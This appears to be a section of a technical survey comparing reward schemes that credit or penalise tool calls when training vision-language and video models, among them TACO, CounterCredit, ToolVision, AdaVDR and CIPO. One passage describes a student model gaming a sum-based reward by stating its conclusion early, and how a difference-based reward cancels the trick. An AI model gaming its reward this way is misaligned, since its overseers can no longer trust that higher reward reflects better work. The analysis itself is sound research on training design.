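Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, train a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images by writing code, for example to crop or enlarge part of the image. The student reasons about the question before it writes any code. At that point, the training program makes it give a short answer. The program does the same again after the student has made its last call and reasoned about the result. A simple rule scores each answer: +1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is missing. The value of the tool use is the difference:

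$$\Delta = r(\text{answer after}) - r(\text{answer before})$$

A call that corrects a wrong answer has a value of +2, and one that makes a right answer wrong has a value of −2. A value of 0 can mean that the student was right both before and after the call, or wrong both times. Feng and colleagues treat these cases differently when they decide which parts of the rollout get credit or blame for the final answer.

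| Before the call | After the call | Value | Parts that get the credit or blame for the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +2 | The whole rollout |
| Right | Right | 0 | Only the reasoning before the call |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | Only the reasoning before the call |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | Only the call and what follows it |

In the second row, the call earns no credit for an answer the student already had. In the third, it is not blamed for failing on a hard question, so the student has less reason to stop trying. Training also uses the value as a second advantage, with a weight of 0.15. The program compares it within the group and drops it when it is negative, because the call is already blamed in the last row.

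Using the difference between the two scores also keeps the student from raising its reward by writing its conclusion into its reasoning early. This would work if the reward were the sum, because the first test would copy the conclusion. With the difference, an early conclusion raises both scores, so the effect cancels out. A student trained on the sum averaged 67.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 72.0% for one trained on the difference. Spreading the credit for the final answer over the whole rollout, instead of following the table, gave 70.0%.

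However, a student that makes three calls gets one value for all of them, so a useless call can share the credit for a useful one. A call that raises the student's confidence in an answer it would have given anyway has a value of 0. When a wrong answer becomes right, the cause may be the additional reasoning after the call rather than the image the call returned.

### A second comparison with random images

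CounterCredit, Peng and colleagues' method, measures each call separately and uses probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. It applies the two tests from their audit of judges' rewards, which check whether the student needed a crop and whether it used that crop.

Let h be everything in the student's context before a call, c the call, and o the crop it returns. U is the probability that the student then gives to the correct option, relative to all the options in the question. The decision value D compares making the call with answering immediately:

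$$D = U(h, c, o) - U(h)$$

The evidence value E compares the real crop with three random patches õ of the same size, taken from the same image:

$$E = U(h, c, o) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} U(h, c, \tilde{o}_k)$$

The smaller of the two values, q, determines the payment. A call passes if q exceeds 0.05 and the final answer is right. Every other call costs 0.05. For a whole rollout, the price added to the outcome reward is

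$$P = \min\Big\{0.7,\; 0.5\sum_{\text{passed}} (q_i - 0.05)\Big\} - 0.05 \times (\text{number of other calls})$$

The table applies this formula to four calls that the student made before reinforcement learning.

| What happened | U, answering now | U, random patches | U, real crop | D | E | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crop showed which side of a dog a shopping cart was on | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.48 | +0.215 |
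| The crop raised confidence, but random patches raised it more | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.23 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| The crop confirmed the colour of a shovel | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.05 |
| The crop left out the man the question was about | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.18 | −0.78 | −0.39 | −0.05 |

In the second row, the student became more confident just because it received an image. A reward based on D alone would have reinforced this call. In the third row, random patches made the student do worse, so the real crop looks useful by comparison, but the student could already answer correctly without it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty discourages double-checking, which might be worthwhile on unfamiliar images.

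A student can make at most six calls, so the penalties for calls total at most 0.3. A right answer therefore earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0. The penalty also offsets lucky passes. In tests where random patches replaced the real crop, about 2.5% of the patches passed, and the average reward for a random patch was negative.

### How normalisation can turn a small charge into a large one

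GRPO's division by the standard deviation can greatly magnify a penalty of 0.05. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are right, but four make no call and earn a reward of 1, while four make one unnecessary call and earn 0.95. After normalisation, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four answers were right and four wrong. A penalty of 0.5 would produce the same advantages.

Peng and colleagues avoid this by normalising only the outcome reward O and adding the price P separately:

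$$A = \frac{O - \bar{O}}{\max\{\mathrm{std}(O),\, 0.15\}} + (P - \bar{P})$$

The bars denote group averages. In the example, the advantages are now +0.025 and −0.025, so training only slightly discourages the unnecessary call. If no attempt in a group is correct, the program doesn't apply the penalty for calling the tool.

### Payments matter more than charges

Peng and colleagues trained the same student with several versions of the reward. In the table, accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks, and the other numbers are for V*. A call fails if D or E is 0.05 or less. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

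| Reward | Accuracy | Calls per question | Share of calls that fail | Calls that pass, per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 65.0% | 2.68 | 88.2% | 0.32 |
| Outcome only | 68.9% | 1.84 | 82.1% | 0.33 |
| Outcome and whether the tool corrected the answer | 71.6% | 2.45 | 62.9% | 0.91 |
| Charges without payments | 70.0% | 1.35 | 62.2% | 0.51 |
| Payments without charges | 73.1% | 2.70 | 48.7% | 1.39 |
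| Full reward, normalised together | 64.5% | 0.78 | 62.5% | 0.29 |
| Full reward | 76.1% | 1.78 | 31.4% | 1.22 |

With the full reward, the student made about as many calls as with the outcome reward alone, but nearly four times as many of them were both needed and used. Two more training runs with the full reward averaged 75.6% and 76.4%, so the 7-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The third row shows Peng and colleagues' version of the idea in *TACO*, which beat the outcome reward by 2.7 points but left many calls that failed a test.

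The version without positive rewards resembles the judge that Yang and colleagues used, which only gave penalties. The student trained with this version made fewer than half as many useful calls as the student trained with the full reward, and its accuracy was 6.1 points lower. It still made slightly more useful calls than the student trained on outcomes alone. A small, well-targeted penalty therefore didn't eliminate the useful calls that the student already made, but it taught far fewer new ones than positive rewards did.

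Normalising the whole reward together had a much worse effect. The student made only 0.78 calls per question, and its average accuracy fell below its starting point. On V* it scored 62.8%, while the original model had scored 77.0% without any tool. Omitted calls alone can't explain a lower score than a model gets with no calls at all, so this training must have done other damage too. This version also lacked the lower limit of 0.15 in the formula, so normalisation may not be the only cause.

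The share of failing calls depends on the same tests that the full reward trains for, which favours the version trained with that reward. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by stopping each rollout at its first call and making the student answer with no crop, a random patch or the real crop.

| Training | No crop | Random patch | Real crop | Complete rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
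| Outcome only | 77.5% | 74.7% | 76.4% | 80.1% |
| Full reward | 78.5% | 74.3% | 85.3% | 89.5% |

Without a crop, the two students were about equally accurate. The real crop raised accuracy by 6.8 points for the student trained with the full reward and lowered it by 1.1 points for the other. The gain in complete rollouts was also largest, at 15.8 points, for the smallest objects, where a close look should help most.

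These results show that the student's calls became more useful, but not how often it still failed to crop when it should have. A student can make more useful calls by aiming its crops better, without getting better at deciding when to crop.

### Measuring the benefit before training

*ToolVision* compares the student with and without tools on each question, rather than at each call. Before reinforcement learning, the student answers each question 16 times without tools. If it is right eight times or fewer, it tries eight more times with the option of using tools. The results determine the size of a bonus for using tools on that question.

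| Result before training | Bonus | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| At least two right answers with a tool, at most one without | 0.5 | 8,460 |
| Exactly one right answer with a tool | 0.2 | 6,481 |
| Right in 9 to 15 of the 16 attempts without tools | 0 | 9,980 |

The first two rows count only the eight attempts with tools available. During training, the student earns the bonus if it uses a tool, gets no errors from its calls and answers correctly. A correct answer also adds 1, correct formatting adds 0.2, and each call after the sixth subtracts 0.05.

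Without any bonus, the student stopped calling tools, even as its total reward rose. A bonus of 0.2 on every question led to lower accuracy on all eight benchmarks that measure it, and to larger errors on a counting test. On V*, the student scored 77.0% instead of 85.9%. It also performed more pointless operations, such as displaying the unmodified image again. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the right questions, because the uniform bonus was also smaller on the questions with the clearest need.

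The way *ToolVision* selects questions can give the largest bonus to a question on which the tool contributes nothing. Suppose a student gets a question right half of the time with or without a tool, but always calls one when it can. It has a 96% chance of at least two right answers in eight attempts, all of them with a tool, so the question gets the largest bonus. Sun and colleagues found that many models call tools on easy tasks even without a reward for doing so, whereas *ToolVision* assumes that a student that can answer directly will do so before any reward favours calls. Comparing the success rates with and without tools would be a safer test, and the necessary attempts already exist.

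The opposite problem matters more for omitted calls. If the student never tries a tool in the eight attempts, it can't get a right answer with one, so the question counts as one where tools bring no clear benefit and drops out of the training set. This removes questions where the student habitually omits a call that would help.

### Asking the current student to do without a call

*AdaVDR* repeats the measurement throughout training. The student is a 9-billion-parameter model that answers questions about videos, with tools for finding moments and objects in a video and for searching the web. To test an image search that identifies a person, the program prompts the current student to identify that person directly from the video. The search gets half credit if the student succeeds and full credit if it fails. A call earns credit only if it helps find a correct clue that no earlier call found.

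The half credit improved the student's choice of calls. On VideoDR, an existing benchmark, the share of necessary calls rose from 54.6% to 76.2% and accuracy from 59.0% to 66.0%. On VDR-EE, a benchmark that *AdaVDR* introduced, the share rose from 53.2% to 74.5% and accuracy from 52.0% to 55.2%.

These are shares of executed calls, which can rise even when omissions become more common. For example, if a student goes from six necessary and five unnecessary calls to three necessary and one unnecessary, its share of necessary calls rises from 55% to 75% even though it makes half as many of them. The student here doesn't seem to have made fewer necessary calls. Judging by the average number of turns, it made about 12.7 calls per VideoDR question without the half credit and 10.7 with it. The number of necessary calls would then have risen from roughly 6.9 to 8.1 per question, though it is unknown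 how many more the student needed.

A harsher discount, which gave calls the student could do without only 20% of the credit, worked less well. The student made 9.1 calls per VideoDR question, and its accuracy fell to 61%. The drop is only five questions, because VideoDR has 100, but VDR-EE showed the same pattern. The reduced credit may have discouraged some calls that still provided useful evidence.

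### What a direct answer receives

None of these four rewards separately penalizes the model for answering directly when it should have called a tool, though they can affect omissions indirectly in different ways.

In Feng and colleagues' method, a rollout without a call has no tool value and gets only the outcome reward. A wrong direct answer is fully blamed, but a call that fails to help with a hard question isn't blamed for the final answer. This should encourage the student to try its tools on questions it can't answer. But a lucky guess without a call still gets full credit.

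With CounterCredit, a direct answer receives neither a bonus nor a penalty. A right answer after a useful call can score almost 1.5, so a lucky guess that scores 1 may fall below the group average. A failed rollout loses 0.05 for every call, even a sensible one, so a student that calls the tool and fails scores slightly lower than one that guesses wrong. When Peng and colleagues applied the penalty only to rollouts with right answers, accuracy on V* fell from 89.5% to 87.4%, the number of calls rose from 1.78 to 2.27, and the share of failing calls rose from 31.4% to 44.1%. The broader penalty therefore seems worthwhile, even if it falls on some needed calls.

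*ToolVision* explicitly leaves direct answers unpenalised, even on questions where tools help, but they miss the bonus. This can matter because training compares attempts within a group. Suppose four of eight attempts are right with a tool and earn 1.7, two are right without one and earn 1.2, and two are wrong and earn 0.2. The average is 1.2, so training neither encourages nor discourages the correct direct answers. Without the bonus, the average would be 0.95 and training would reinforce them. If none of the eight attempts uses a tool, the bonus has no effect.

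*AdaVDR* lists the clues each question requires, so it could identify the ones the student never found. But it adds credit only to calls that found a clue, and this credit is never negative. No step is penalized for a missing clue, so only the outcome reward can discourage the omission.

*HiPRAG* does score steps without a call, but by a judge's verdict instead of a comparison with and without the search.

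### Forcing the call that the student left out

A direct test for an omitted call starts at a step where the student made no call. The program restores the situation just before that step and lets the student continue in two ways. In one set of continuations, the student proceeds without a call. In the other, the program makes it call a tool, gives it the result and lets it finish. The value of the missing call is the difference in success:

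$$M(h) = \Pr(\text{correct} \mid h, \text{forced call}) - \Pr(\text{correct} \mid h, \text{no call})$$

This is the same idea as CounterCredit's decision value, but at the steps that CounterCredit never examines.

In the question about Paris and Oslo, the student has looked up the temperature in Paris and is about to guess the one in Oslo. If it is right 50% of the time when it guesses and 95% of the time when the program makes it call the weather tool, M is 0.45, and the student has omitted a valuable call. If the student is about to add 7 and 5, forcing it to use a calculator will hardly change its success rate, so M is close to zero and answering directly is the right decision.

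A training program could use M as a penalty on the step where the student failed to call the tool. It could also train the student on forced continuations that succeed. Unlike a penalty, these would give a student that never calls a tool successful calls to imitate, and imitation reduced missing calls the most in Dariani and colleagues' experiments.

The result depends on which model writes the forced call. If the student writes it, M measures whether the student would benefit from the tool with its current skills, so a badly worded search could make a necessary call look useless. If a stronger model writes it, M measures whether the tool could help a student that used it well, but the stronger model may make a call the student couldn't have thought of. Developers who want to know whether the student made a mistake should probably use the student's own calls, while those looking for skills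 worth teaching may learn more from the stronger model's.

### How close branching methods come

Some training methods already restart rollouts partway through and compare different continuations. *CIPO* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to teach a student whether to call a single tool or a "skill", a packaged sequence of calls such as searching for a file, reading it and extracting an answer.

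The program finds the first step in a rollout where both options were available. It replaces the student's choice with the other option and lets the student finish the task. It then compares the two rewards:

$$\Delta = R(\text{alternative}) - R(\text{original})$$

If the alternative did better, its reward goes up and the original's goes down by the same limited amount. Both rollouts then enter the usual comparison within the group, so the student can learn from an action it hadn't chosen.

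This helped in Li and colleagues' experiments. A judge counted an average of 36.5% of tasks as at least partly solved across three benchmarks and two student models, compared with 29.3% after ordinary GRPO with the same kinds of action. Branching at a random suitable step instead of the first one gave 34.9%. For omitted calls, the best place to branch may be the last step, where the student stops looking and answers.

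*CIPO* already has most of what a forced-call test requires, but it always compares one kind of call with another. To test for omissions, the program would have to replace a direct answer with a call. The student would also need a rule for choosing the tool, whereas *CIPO* can derive the choice from the call it replaces.

*Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) presents AXPO, a method for students that can use Python, search the web and enlarge images. According to Peng and colleagues, AXPO keeps the reasoning before a call, has the student rewrite the call and everything after it, and scores the new version by its outcome. This can show that a better call was possible at a step where the student made a poor one. AXPO doesn't test steps where the student made no call, although the program could similarly restart from the reasoning before a direct answer.

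### What the extra measurements cost

Branching methods limit the number of rollouts by testing only a few steps. CIPO runs four rollouts per task, including at most two branches, so it needs no more rollouts than ordinary training with the same group size. AXPO generates four new continuations from each selected point and limits them to 25% of all rollouts. With 100 questions and eight rollouts each, that would allow 200 extra continuations, enough to test 50 points.

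A reliable forced-call test would need many more continuations. If forcing a call raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, four continuations with the forced call and four without estimate that 30-point difference with a standard error of about 32 points. Even with 16 of each, the standard error is 16 points. Testing one step in each of the 800 rollouts with four of each would add 6,400 continuations. Noisy estimates can still be useful as a training signal because the errors average out over many questions, but they can't reliably identify individual omissions.

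Measuring the probability of the correct answer takes less compute than completing many rollouts. CounterCredit needs five such measurements per call, and although the student doesn't have to write any text for them, they added 24% to the time for each training step. A forced-call test would take longer per step because the student has to write a call and the tool has to run. CounterCredit also saves time by skipping rollouts with wrong answers, but a test for omissions would have to include them because a missing call is a likely reason for a wrong answer.

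All these measurements require a known correct answer or some other reliable check of the result. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case. For free-form answers, Peng and colleagues used the average log-probability of the words in the reference answer. They raised the threshold from 0.05 to 0.44 because random patches would have passed the old one 16.6% of the time. This method also requires a short reference answer, because a report or a computer program can be correct in many forms, and a low probability for one of them is weak evidence of the student's chances of success.

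Separating the effect of a tool's result from the effect of the interruption requires a neutral result for comparison. A random patch works reasonably well for crops, although it can mislead the student, as in the shovel example. Peng and colleagues have no equivalent for tools that return text. The student would infer from an empty search result that the search had failed, and might be distracted by an unrelated web page. A random number from a calculator would be harmful, so the real result would look valuable even if the student could have worked it out alone.
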